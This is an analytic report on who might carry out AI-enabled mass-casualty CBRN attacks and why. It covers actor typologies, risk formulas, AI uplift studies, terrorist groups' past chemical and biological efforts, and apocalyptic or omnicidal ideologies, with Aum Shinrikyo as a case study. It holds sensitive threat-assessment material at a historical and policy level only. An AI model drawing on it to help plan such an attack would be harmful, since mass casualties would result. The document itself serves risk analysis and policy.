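# Threat actors and motivation in AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

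## Kinds of actors and what an attack demands of them

A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill or injure very many people. Most attackers have used guns, bombs, vehicles or aircraft, but a few have tried chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These are, respectively, poisons, disease agents and the toxins that organisms produce, radioactive material spread without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear explosives. Some of these weapons could in principle kill far more people than any bomb a private group could build, yet few people have tried to use them and almost none have come near that scale. Because some AI models can answer advanced scientific questions, governments, AI companies and terrorism researchers are asking whether such attacks will remain rare and limited in scale.

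In one public count, START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, found 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors, nearly all with an ideological motive, pursued or used CBRN weapons (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 ended earlier because the plotters gave up or the authorities stepped in. The weapons themselves are known to have killed 546 people over the 35 years, on average fewer than two per attack. The true figure is probably higher, since 28 of the attacks have no reliable public death count.

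### How many casualties count

There is no agreed casualty threshold for a mass-casualty attack. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes CBRN weapons from "weapons of mass destruction", a term it reserves for weapons that would cause catastrophic casualties, widespread disruption or economic damage beyond all but the largest conventional attacks. Most use of poisons by non-state actors has fallen well short of that. Governments have tended to blur the distinction. *Navigating the CBRN landscape of 2010 and beyond* (2010), a study from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, found that six countries, NATO and the EU treated any CBRN incident as inherently catastrophic and did not consider smaller ones.

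Sources that give numbers use very different thresholds. Binder singles out individuals whose plots killed five or more people. OpenAI's policy on testing and releasing its models defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The known deaths in Binder's count total about a twentieth of that, so any estimate of how likely such an epidemic is must rely on indirect evidence.

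The size of an attack also depends on whether one counts the dead or the injured. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) recounts how followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon salmonella poisoning in 1984 to try to sway a local election. The attack was large by number of injuries, but nobody died.

### Intent, capability and freedom from interruption

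An attack requires the same actor to have intent, capability and freedom from interruption at the same time. Intent is a wish to carry out the attack that is strong enough to act on. Capability is the skill, money, materials and organisation that the attack takes. Freedom from interruption means that no police officer, informer, frightened accomplice or accident stops the work before it is finished. A shortage of any one is enough to prevent the attack. A hundred people with intent but no skill will not produce an attack, and neither will a hundred virologists without intent, unless people from the two groups find each other.

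Versions of this frame are common in the field. Intelligence agencies look mainly at intent and capability, according to the European Leadership Network. ADF Magazine's *Extremist groups seek CBRN weapons* (2015) reports that the terrorism researcher James Forest adds a third part, opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a familiar national security formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat consists of actors, their intentions and their capabilities. The multiplication matters because it makes the risk zero if any factor is zero.

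Righetti puts numbers on a single scenario, in which a lone actor engineers a virus and starts an epidemic:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money. L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, where the authorities might find them. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. In the simpler frame, A and L correspond to capability, O mostly to freedom from interruption, R to intent, and E and D to consequences. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for science graduates and for everyone else, because aptitude differs so much between these groups.

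An attacker must also have capability and intent at the same time, but capability takes months or years to build, and intent may not last that long. Righetti estimates how long would-be attackers persist, using past plots and a survey of forecasters, with data on diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. Of those willing to put in one month, about 32% would keep going for three months and about 8% for a year. The range for the one-year figure is 2% to 30%, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. One plausible reason for giving up is that easier weapons are available. Of the 32 CBRN plots that Binder lists as abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons.

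### Who the actors are

The table sorts actors into six kinds. Its cases and sums of money come from Righetti, Binder and the European Leadership Network. The aims it lists are typical, but there are many exceptions.

| Kind of actor | Typical resources | Typical aims | A known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | One to five people, personal savings, equipment at home | Revenge for a grievance, or a cause shared with a movement that gives no orders | The ricin plot in Cologne, 2018 |
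| Cult | Devoted members, shared property, sometimes great wealth | Fulfilling a prophecy, protecting the leader or the group | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, 1995 |
| Terrorist organisation | Dozens to thousands of members; for al-Qaeda, an income of about $30 million a year | Political or religious change, publicity, recruits | Islamic State's 76 or more chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq, 2014–2017 |
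| Insider | Training and access that come with a job; little money | Grievance, recognition, sometimes ideology | The 2001 anthrax letters, whose suspected sender was a US government scientist who never stood trial |
| Criminal | Usually one person with ordinary means | Revenge, extortion, profit | A gang's release of a chemical irritant in Hawaiian nightclubs, 2015–2017 |
| State | Laboratories, armed forces, budgets from tens of millions to tens of billions of dollars | Deterrence, military advantage, killing opponents | Rhodesia's programme, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s |

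A lone actor is an individual or very small group that no organisation or state directs. Righetti sets the limit at five people, who may share an organisation's beliefs. An insider is a person whose job gives legitimate access to dangerous materials or knowledge. The kinds overlap, and Righetti classes the suspect in the anthrax case, who was also an insider, as a lone actor.

How often people act alone depends heavily on why they act. Formal groups account for 64% of the events in Binder's main database and individuals for 14%. In a smaller START database of 71 purely criminal events, individuals account for 87%. Both databases use public records and overrepresent the United States, where court papers are easier to get, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact shares.

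### Motive and resources are separate questions

An actor's resources don't reliably indicate its motive. HCSS describes a common belief that connects the two, in which states could acquire CBRN weapons but hold back from using them, while non-state actors would use them but cannot get them. HCSS also found that experts did not share the official view. By Righetti's figures, the cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, roughly twice what South Africa spent on its state biological programme, though the comparison is loose because the cult's total includes chemical weapons. A violent organisation with money also doesn't necessarily want such a weapon. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, calls it ill-informed to assume that terrorists mainly want to kill as many people as they can.

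So an actor needs two descriptions, one of what it wants and one of what it has. For the second, Righetti uses five tiers.

| Tier | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic, at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | One to five, with doctorates in a relevant field | Possibly a university's | $10,000 to $1 million |
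| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant doctorates, plausibly with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and universities, probably with state ties | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

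The two lowest tiers have the same budget but differ in training and laboratory access, and the budgets of the upper three overlap, so budget alone does not determine an actor's tier. Aum Shinrikyo's spending fits either the third or the fourth tier. The Soviet biological programme, at an estimated $35 billion, is above the top of the scale. Righetti's analysis focuses on lone actors, especially non-experts, because they are among the least able to succeed today and so AI could make the most difference to them. Righetti treats the resulting estimate as roughly a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, since better-equipped actors could use the same systems.

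A newer scheme splits the ladder into six attributes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates an actor on skill with AI, prior knowledge of the relevant science, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It is aimed at developers of open-weight models, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and which the developer cannot recall after release. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all, which allows 12,500 combinations. Organisation ranges from a handful of people doing everything to institutions with a hundred or more members, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

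One of Zhang's worked examples shows the difference. It describes a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the plan for months. This person does not fit well into Righetti's tiers, because their training suggests the second tier but their budget is below the minimum for the first. Zhang argues that a safety test designed around this researcher should check whether an AI model helps with planning, because the researcher already knows the science.

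The two schemes also lack detail in different places. Zhang distinguishes finely between small sums of money, which is useful because nearly all of the plots in a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. But the top money level starts at $10 million and has no ceiling, so Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union would share it. Righetti's tiers separate such actors better. Neither scheme grades motive. Zhang's attributes cover only capacities that would help someone do harm with AI, so a harmless scientist and a murderous one can have identical profiles.

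AI companies are often vaguer than either. Zhang collected every description of the people twelve developers were worried about from their safety policies as of April 2026. Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject, and OpenAI's to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no CBRN actor at all. In the plain sense, a novice is anyone without specialist training in the relevant science, which includes many people with less background than OpenAI has in mind. Two companies can therefore both report that their models give novices little help after testing people with quite different backgrounds.

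### Tacit knowledge and uplift

Money and a degree are not enough to make an actor capable, because much scientific skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and supervision and can't get from written instructions. Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first is merely unwritten, and a patient expert could explain it. The second is skill of the hands and eyes, like the ability to ride a bicycle. The third comes from belonging to a community of people who do the work, much as fluency in a language does. It is much less clear that an explanation can convey the second and third kinds.

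Historical evidence suggests that tacit knowledge has mattered considerably. The European Leadership Network attributes the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks to a lack of it, and the limits of Islamic State's chemical programme to how few members had advanced technical knowledge. Binder finds that non-state actors in general lack significant chemical or biological skill. The European Leadership Network reads the Cologne plot as a sign that the barrier is falling, since the people involved had no prior expertise. That is a reasonable warning about small attacks, but the plot hurt nobody, and killing thousands of people is much harder than making some quantity of a toxin.

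Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people an AI model and a similar group only the internet, then setting both the same tasks. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, run by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. This is a large effect on knowledge, but the result does not measure laboratory skill or the desire to hurt people.

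In Righetti's formula, AI uplift mainly affects L and O, the laboratory and operational terms, but it can also affect intent. Righetti's strong-uplift scenario doubles the share of science graduates and other non-specialists who would try, which makes sense if people are more willing to attempt what looks possible. The effect of uplift also depends on persistence, because most novices would give up within three to six months. AI that helps only the most patient few would therefore barely change the overall success rate. To change it much, a model would have to speed up the work enough to help people who would otherwise quit, and experts disagree about how close current models are to this.

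## Why terrorist organisations have rarely used such weapons

### What the counts include

CBRN attacks are a tiny part of terrorism. START's database lists 284 CBRN attacks and attempted attacks, while the Global Terrorism Database, which covers all kinds of terrorism since 1970, has about 21,500 attacks in Europe alone, as Righetti notes. CBRN attacks have not been unusually deadly either. By Binder's count, the agent killed someone in 65 of the 284 attacks (23%) and injured someone in 159. About 25% of all terrorist attacks in Europe killed someone. The comparison is rough, since some attackers in both sets had no wish to kill, but it does not suggest that using a CBRN weapon instead of a conventional one made an attacker more likely to kill anyone.

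Righetti, working from a 2024 version of the START database, reports that 263 of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, or 45%, were successful. That percentage is a poor guide to how often a group that wants a working weapon gets one, because the 263 is almost certainly a count of attacks and attempted attacks, not of weapons obtained. In Binder's report, the figures in the "success" column are attacks divided by events. *Breaking taboos*, an article in the Journal of Peace Research about insurgents and CBRN weapons, uses an earlier version of the data and gives 224 uses among 517 cases of pursuit between 1990 and 2017. Righetti's 263 falls between that 224 and Binder's 284. Such a count would include a group that released something harmless as a success but treat a group that had its poison ready when the police arrived as a failure.

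Righetti also takes two biological counts from the database, 130 and 13. The 130 are events in which any group or individual pursued a biological agent, including toxins such as ricin, which cannot spread from person to person. Individuals acting alone account for 48 of these events, and the 13 appear to be what remains of those 48 after Righetti removes the toxin cases. The larger count covers organisations but includes many plain poisonings, while the smaller one excludes organisations. Binder's figures suggest a number in between. About half of the biological events in Binder's count involved a toxin, which leaves roughly 65, by actors of every kind, that did not. Few of those progressed far towards an attack, and Binder has found no attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin.

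Most violent organisations have never used a CBRN weapon, but a handful have used them repeatedly. Chemicals account for 83.5% of the 284 recorded attacks and biological agents for 9.9%. The number of attacks rose quickly in the early 1990s and has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Apart from 22 events that the Chinese government attributed to a single group in 1998, Binder traces the three big surges to the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the attacks happened during an active insurgency. Binder thinks researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists, since insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work, and use chemicals as a weapon of war.

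### How an organisation chooses a weapon

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in a CSIS brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), that most terrorist groups want publicity, recruits and political change, and can get these without killing thousands of people. They find that most groups have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, and that even groups that try to kill many civilians often want a symbolic or strategic effect. A shooting or a car driven into a crowd already brings fear, media coverage and political division. But Righetti points out that someone who wants attention might choose an epidemic weapon because nobody has used one before and the shock would be greater.

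Supporters limit what a group can do. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even the Islamic State has a constituency that it would not want to harm in large numbers. This problem is greatest with contagious agents, because attackers cannot control whom they infect. But supporters' tolerance can change, and leaders can work to change it. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling that allowed the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), an analysis of how the Islamic State adopts technology, Broekaert and Clarke write that jihadist groups usually regard a technology as morally neutral, whoever developed it. Their restraint therefore depends more on who would be harmed than on any taboo about the weapon.

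A group that commits scarce money and its few skilled members to an untried weapon has less left for attacks that it knows how to carry out. If the weapon fails, the group has wasted its resources and embarrassed itself in front of supporters and rivals. CSIS's brief describes terrorist groups as conservative for this reason, and even their famous innovations tend to fit the description. The September 11 attacks combined two well-established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Al-Qaeda still hesitated at first over the plan's scale and complexity, according to the US commission that investigated the attacks.

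New weapons also need testing, which gives the authorities more chances to notice. Righetti cites research on terrorism in the United States in which groups lasted an average of 370 days between their first preparatory act and arrest. The figure leaves out groups that were never caught, but it suggests that an organisation under surveillance may have little time for a project that takes a year or more. If the project fails, the group can lose much more than the project itself, because one mistake can expose a whole network or provoke retaliation against the place where the group shelters.

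Finally, the group can compare the weapon with others already available to it. The journalist and terrorism analyst Peter Bergen makes this comparison in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI held one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers responsible. Bergen also cites vehicle attacks that killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and 14 in New Orleans in 2025.

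The comparison is good evidence that guns are the easier way to kill dozens of people, so an organisation that wants to kill fifty has little reason to use a biological weapon. An organisation that wants to kill a million people cannot do it with rifles, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the most that a biological weapon could do. This is because Bergen compares the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since September 11 with letters whose sender may not have wanted many deaths. The FBI's suspect, who never stood trial, may have hoped to win support for an anthrax vaccine programme.

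Some plotters have switched weapons partway through. Binder describes a couple in the United Kingdom who planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then turned to a homemade bomb. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by an Islamic State controller in Syria dropped a chemical plot, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. Binder suspects, but cannot show, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons and given up. If so, the database misses much of the interest in these weapons, and the ease of conventional attacks explains more of terrorists' restraint than the recorded plots suggest.

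### The criteria of Clarke and Newman and of Cronin

In 2007, Clarke and Newman, who study how to prevent crime by making it harder to commit, listed nine features that make a technology attractive to terrorists, under the acronym MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, later proposed ten, many of them the same. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, sort all nineteen features into three groups in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, also in CTC Sentinel (2026).

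| Group | What it covers | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the technology can do, and how dependably | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability | How easily a terrorist can get it and use it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
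| Effect | What it achieves physically and in people's minds | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

"Removable" means that attackers can carry the weapon to where they need it, and "safe" means safe for them. Cronin also expects violent groups to adopt technologies that reinforce one another. Broekaert and Clarke see this in the New Orleans attack, in which the driver combined ordinary consumer products. He scouted the area with smart glasses, found the vehicle through a rental service and chose an electric truck, perhaps because it was quiet.

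Glazzard and colleagues apply the features to generative AI, not to CBRN weapons, and note that nobody has tested either list against evidence. The lists are also unweighted, so they don't show how to rate a nuclear bomb, which is hugely destructive but poor in every other respect. Biological agents do badly on reliability, simplicity and the safety of the people handling them, while some industrial chemicals are at least commercially available. The features therefore favour chemical weapons over biological ones, and biological over nuclear, and START's database shows the same order.

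That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the features under "availability" describe how easy a weapon is to obtain and use, so a much simpler theory, that groups use whatever they can manage, would predict the same order. The lists add an explanation of why a group that could eventually master a difficult weapon might still not start.

Glazzard and colleagues borrow another idea from psychology, the affordance, which is something a tool allows a person to do. A false affordance is a use that the tool seems to offer but does not. Several groups appear to have mistaken a false affordance of poisons for a real one.

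### Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the ricin plots

Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s. Glazzard and colleagues say it developed chemical devices that might have worked but has yet to show a serious ability to use such weapons in an attack. Its leaders claimed to be much further along. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden told a visiting Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material for a nuclear bomb. Bergen considers this almost certainly false and thinks the group had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent and might use them if the United States did so first.

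Al-Qaeda's leaders were clearly interested, but a weapon described as a deterrent serves a political purpose even if nobody uses it or it does not exist. The research also does not appear to have displaced other plans. During the same period, al-Qaeda prepared the hijackings that killed nearly 3,000 people. An organisation that cared only about the number of dead would have had good reason to spend its money on more attacks of that kind.

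Al-Qaeda in Iraq went further and used a chemical. From late 2006 to the middle of 2007, it set off a series of bombs meant to spread chlorine, which is common in the region because water plants use it. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. Adding chlorine to bombs that already worked therefore caused few or no extra deaths. The attacks also drew attention to the group, and US forces tracked down and killed or captured many of the people responsible. This is the clearest case of a false affordance in the record, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such groups avoid chemical weapons on principle.

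The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq and had far greater means. It had some 30,000 fighters, drew about 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, and at one point ruled and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Syrian Kurdish forces, and between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas and put it into bombs and rockets. The gas was much weaker than that used by armies in the First World War. Bergen concludes that the programme was not much more sophisticated than that of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

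A lack of determination cannot explain that result, because over the same years the Islamic State became very good at other weapons. Broekaert and Clarke describe how it improved its vehicle bombs through trial and error and built a drone programme without help from any state. Vehicles and small drones are cheap, easy to get and useful for many purposes, as Cronin's list would predict, and fighters could see at once whether a change had worked. Towards the end of the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2017, however, the vehicle bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the engineers who could build them had died. A chemical programme depends at least as much on a few trained people, so war would have threatened it in the same way.

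The Islamic State's interest extended beyond the battlefield. Binder counts 36 abandoned or interrupted CBRN plots between 2015 and 2020 and links this wave to the group's wider campaign of attacks abroad. But almost all of the group's recorded CBRN activity, like that of other insurgents, involved chemical weapons. Binder finds very little sign of significant biological, radiological or nuclear work by insurgent groups, and describes their interest as exploratory and very low-level. The groups may have had too few technical resources, or they may have judged that such weapons would not help them hold territory.

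The ricin plots are much smaller. In 2003 a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda tried to make the toxin, and in 2018 an Islamic State supporter in Cologne did the same. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who they say had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch and was carrying material suitable for making ricin. No one used a ricin weapon in any of the three cases. Bergen judges that ricin has almost always been a dud in terrorists' hands, despite its fearsome reputation. Like chlorine, it attracts people because it looks like an easy way for an amateur to kill large numbers of people.

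The public record may also miss many such plots. In public sources, Righetti finds about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti consulted believed strongly that more than ten people a year in the country form the intention. If they are right, public records capture fewer than one in thirty. Nobody outside government can check this, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the small number of known plots.

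### Unwilling or unable

The two main explanations for the rarity of CBRN attacks are that terrorist organisations have mostly not wanted these weapons, and that they have tried to acquire or use them and failed. Experts differ on which matters more. CSIS's brief stresses weak interest, though it also lists tacit knowledge, equipment and materials as major constraints. Glazzard and colleagues say terrorists have rarely used chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely because these weapons are difficult to make and use. CNAS (2024), a report from another Washington think tank, takes a similar view of biological weapons. It finds an "unnerving track record" of attempts by non-state actors, which had limited success because the weapons are so complex.

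Much of the disagreement disappears when chemical and biological weapons are considered separately. Several organisations plainly wanted chemical weapons but got disappointing results from them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State used them repeatedly, and neither seems to have stopped because it no longer wanted them. There have been far fewer attempts with living biological agents, so lack of interest, rather than failure, must explain more of the record. Binder finds that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders.

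The two explanations lead to different forecasts if AI or other tools make the weapons easier to build. If organisations don't want them, most groups will keep using guns and bombs, attempts will stay rare, and the added danger will come mainly from the few actors who already want mass death and have no supporters to lose. If organisations wanted the weapons but failed, the danger is more immediate. START's database has 309 plots that never became attacks and more than 200 attacks with no confirmed deaths. With better help, more of the plots would become attacks and more of the attacks would kill, even if no more people tried.

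The forecast based on unwillingness is weak because past restraint may be a product of difficulty. A group that never starts because its members assume they would fail leaves no record of attempts, just like a group that finds the weapon repugnant. Righetti compares two would-be attackers, one who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success, and another who expects three months and a 20% chance. The second is much more likely to begin, even if both hate their enemies equally. On this view, interest would rise as the barriers fell, so decades of low interest would provide no reassurance.

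Rose Hadshar, whose research Righetti draws on, examined organisations that pursued CBRN weapons between 1970 and 2024 and judged whether each would have sought a pandemic agent if modern biology had put one within reach. Hadshar found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. These are one person's judgements about other people's motives, but they suggest that the number of organisations wanting such a weapon would be small but not zero if the technical barrier were gone.

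Other evidence suggests that difficulty does not fully explain why these weapons are so rarely used. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Many more people have advanced training than at the time of the anthrax letters, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is stronger evidence about individuals than about organisations, because few of these graduates have ever had contact with a terrorist recruiter.

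Some terrorist groups have had educated members. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. All five attacks relied on bombs or hijacked aircraft, so the groups used the technical talent they had on methods that already worked. They may not have been able to build a biological weapon, since engineers are not usually trained in virology.

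The Covid-19 pandemic showed what a new virus can do, yet research that Righetti cites found no sign that it made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. This is only a partial test of whether interest can change quickly, because the pandemic made the weapons more vivid without making them easier to build. Interest in a method can also spread suddenly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no connection to a group.

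If such weapons became easier to make, terrorist groups would still have some reasons not to use them. Attacks would be less expensive, less likely to fail and perhaps quicker to prepare, leaving the police less time to notice. But supporters would be no more willing to die, and a group that wants territory would still have no use for a ruined country. Former members of Boko Haram have described terrorists' willingness to adopt AI, but none of the uses they reported involved weapons of mass destruction, so their accounts do not establish whether this restraint would last. The argument that difficulty alone has held groups back is strongest for chemical weapons, which groups have already been willing to use and can aim at an enemy. For an agent that might kill their own people, the argument also requires the assumption that the groups' aims would change along with their abilities.

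In their survey *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) expect the potential for an attack that causes true mass destruction to persist and perhaps grow, citing technologies that make acquisition easier and the precedent set by groups like the Islamic State. They also warn the authorities not to exaggerate the danger. If difficulty has been holding organisations back, fewer should give up halfway or switch to bombs as the work gets easier. This change might show up first in unfinished plots, which Binder believes may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

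## Apocalyptic, omnicidal and anti-human motives

Concern for supporters, territory and reputation restrains an organisation only if it wants people to be alive after the attack, as most violent organisations do. The philosopher Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity.

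A few belief systems remove this restraint. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines violence by non-state actors that could cause human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. The extreme case is omnicide, the killing of all humans. Terrorists usually want to send a message, and an omnicidal attack would leave nobody to receive it. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that the intended audience might be God, nature or some future species. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) cites the terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, who observe that apocalyptic groups don't worry about offending political constituents because they believe they are fighting the final battle.

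Even these actors usually have a goal beyond killing, such as a purified world, a recovering biosphere or an end to pain, and have concluded that they can't achieve it while most people are alive. In practice this is nearly the same as valuing death itself, since they count each additional death as progress.

### Three ideologies

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ideologies that could plausibly lead a group to this conclusion. One is cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. It appears at the extremes of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. The groups they cite as examples behaved very differently. Aum Shinrikyo attacked strangers. The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, a white supremacist Christian group in Arkansas, hoped that a race war would hasten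 the return of Christ. Heaven's Gate harmed nobody outside the group, but 39 of its members killed themselves in March 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft they believed was following a comet.

Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, must end so that other species can flourish. They draw on deep ecology, a philosophy which holds that animals and even landscapes have value of their own. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity a "virus" and a "cancer". In 1989 a contributor to Earth First! Journal, a radical environmentalist magazine, called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button to sacrifice himself if it meant millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman report no attempt to act on any of these statements. Torres adds that the great majority of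 environmentalist movements have been peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which thinks the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion.

Strong negative utilitarianism is a moral theory that values only the reduction of suffering, not happiness. Taken literally, it supports ending human life as the surest way to end human suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958, describing a benevolent "world-exploder" who kills everyone. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted the idea as its platform.

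### Motives, aims and intended survivors

An actor's ideology does not determine the actor's aims. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims and treats them as largely independent of motives. Many dangerous actors have only one of these aims as an ultimate goal, though the aims can overlap. The examples below come from Torres's earlier work and from Kallenborn and Ackerman, and they match the four aims only approximately.

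| Aim | Intended survivors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a large part of humanity | A smaller population or a chosen few | RISE, a group in Chicago that wanted to repopulate the Earth |
| Destroying civilisation | Possibly almost everyone, without modern technology | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to bring down industrial society |
| Triggering a global or apocalyptic war | The faithful | Aum Shinrikyo |
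| Causing human extinction | Nobody | The Gaia Liberation Front |

Because human extinction leaves no survivors, an actor who wants it must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. In 2016, Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. Heaven's Gate was suicidal but not omnicidal, and several other groups wanted nearly everyone dead but expected to survive.

Wanting survivors limits what an actor can do. RISE needed a planet that could still support life, so Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that it would have had no use for a catastrophe that made the Earth uninhabitable. A group that wants its own members to survive a disaster also has the hard problem of protecting them from it. Torres notes that a negative utilitarian, who wants to abolish suffering, would instead prefer a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone, since a partial success would leave many people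 alive and in pain. Most attacks within reach of a small group would therefore make the world worse by that attacker's own standard.

Actors who want some people to survive are still dangerous. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a summary of a 2023 Stanford conference, describes a talk in which Torres discussed people who set out to kill on a vast scale. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history, though none of them sought to end all human life.

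Apocalyptic language is also a poor guide to a group's aims. In August 2016, Torres listed the Islamic State among apocalyptic movements close to omnicide, citing its expectation of a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq. That December, Torres argued that using weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions have some basis, but only the second concerns the group's goal. Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, warned in 2020 against applying the label "apocalyptic terrorism" too freely, because groups change how much they stress the end of the world as their fortunes change, partly to attract and keep members.

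### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best available evidence of what happens when an apocalyptic group has money and scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. He took Armageddon from Christianity, and the cult expected it to be a third world war that only people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, which condenses Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument, Asahara expected to emerge from this war as a new Christ, and the cult hoped to start it between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years before the cult's best-known attack.

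In November 1989, members of Asahara's cult murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and a group of followers ran for the Japanese parliament in 1990 and lost. Kallenborn and Ackerman place the cult's turn to violence after this defeat, although the murders came before it. The defeat may have made Asahara willing to kill a wider range of people.

Aum had tens of thousands of followers, who gave it access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its weapons programmes used only part of that money, so funding was probably not what held it back. Aum also deliberately recruited Japanese science graduates. A man with graduate training in virology led its biological work, and an organic chemist led its chemical work.

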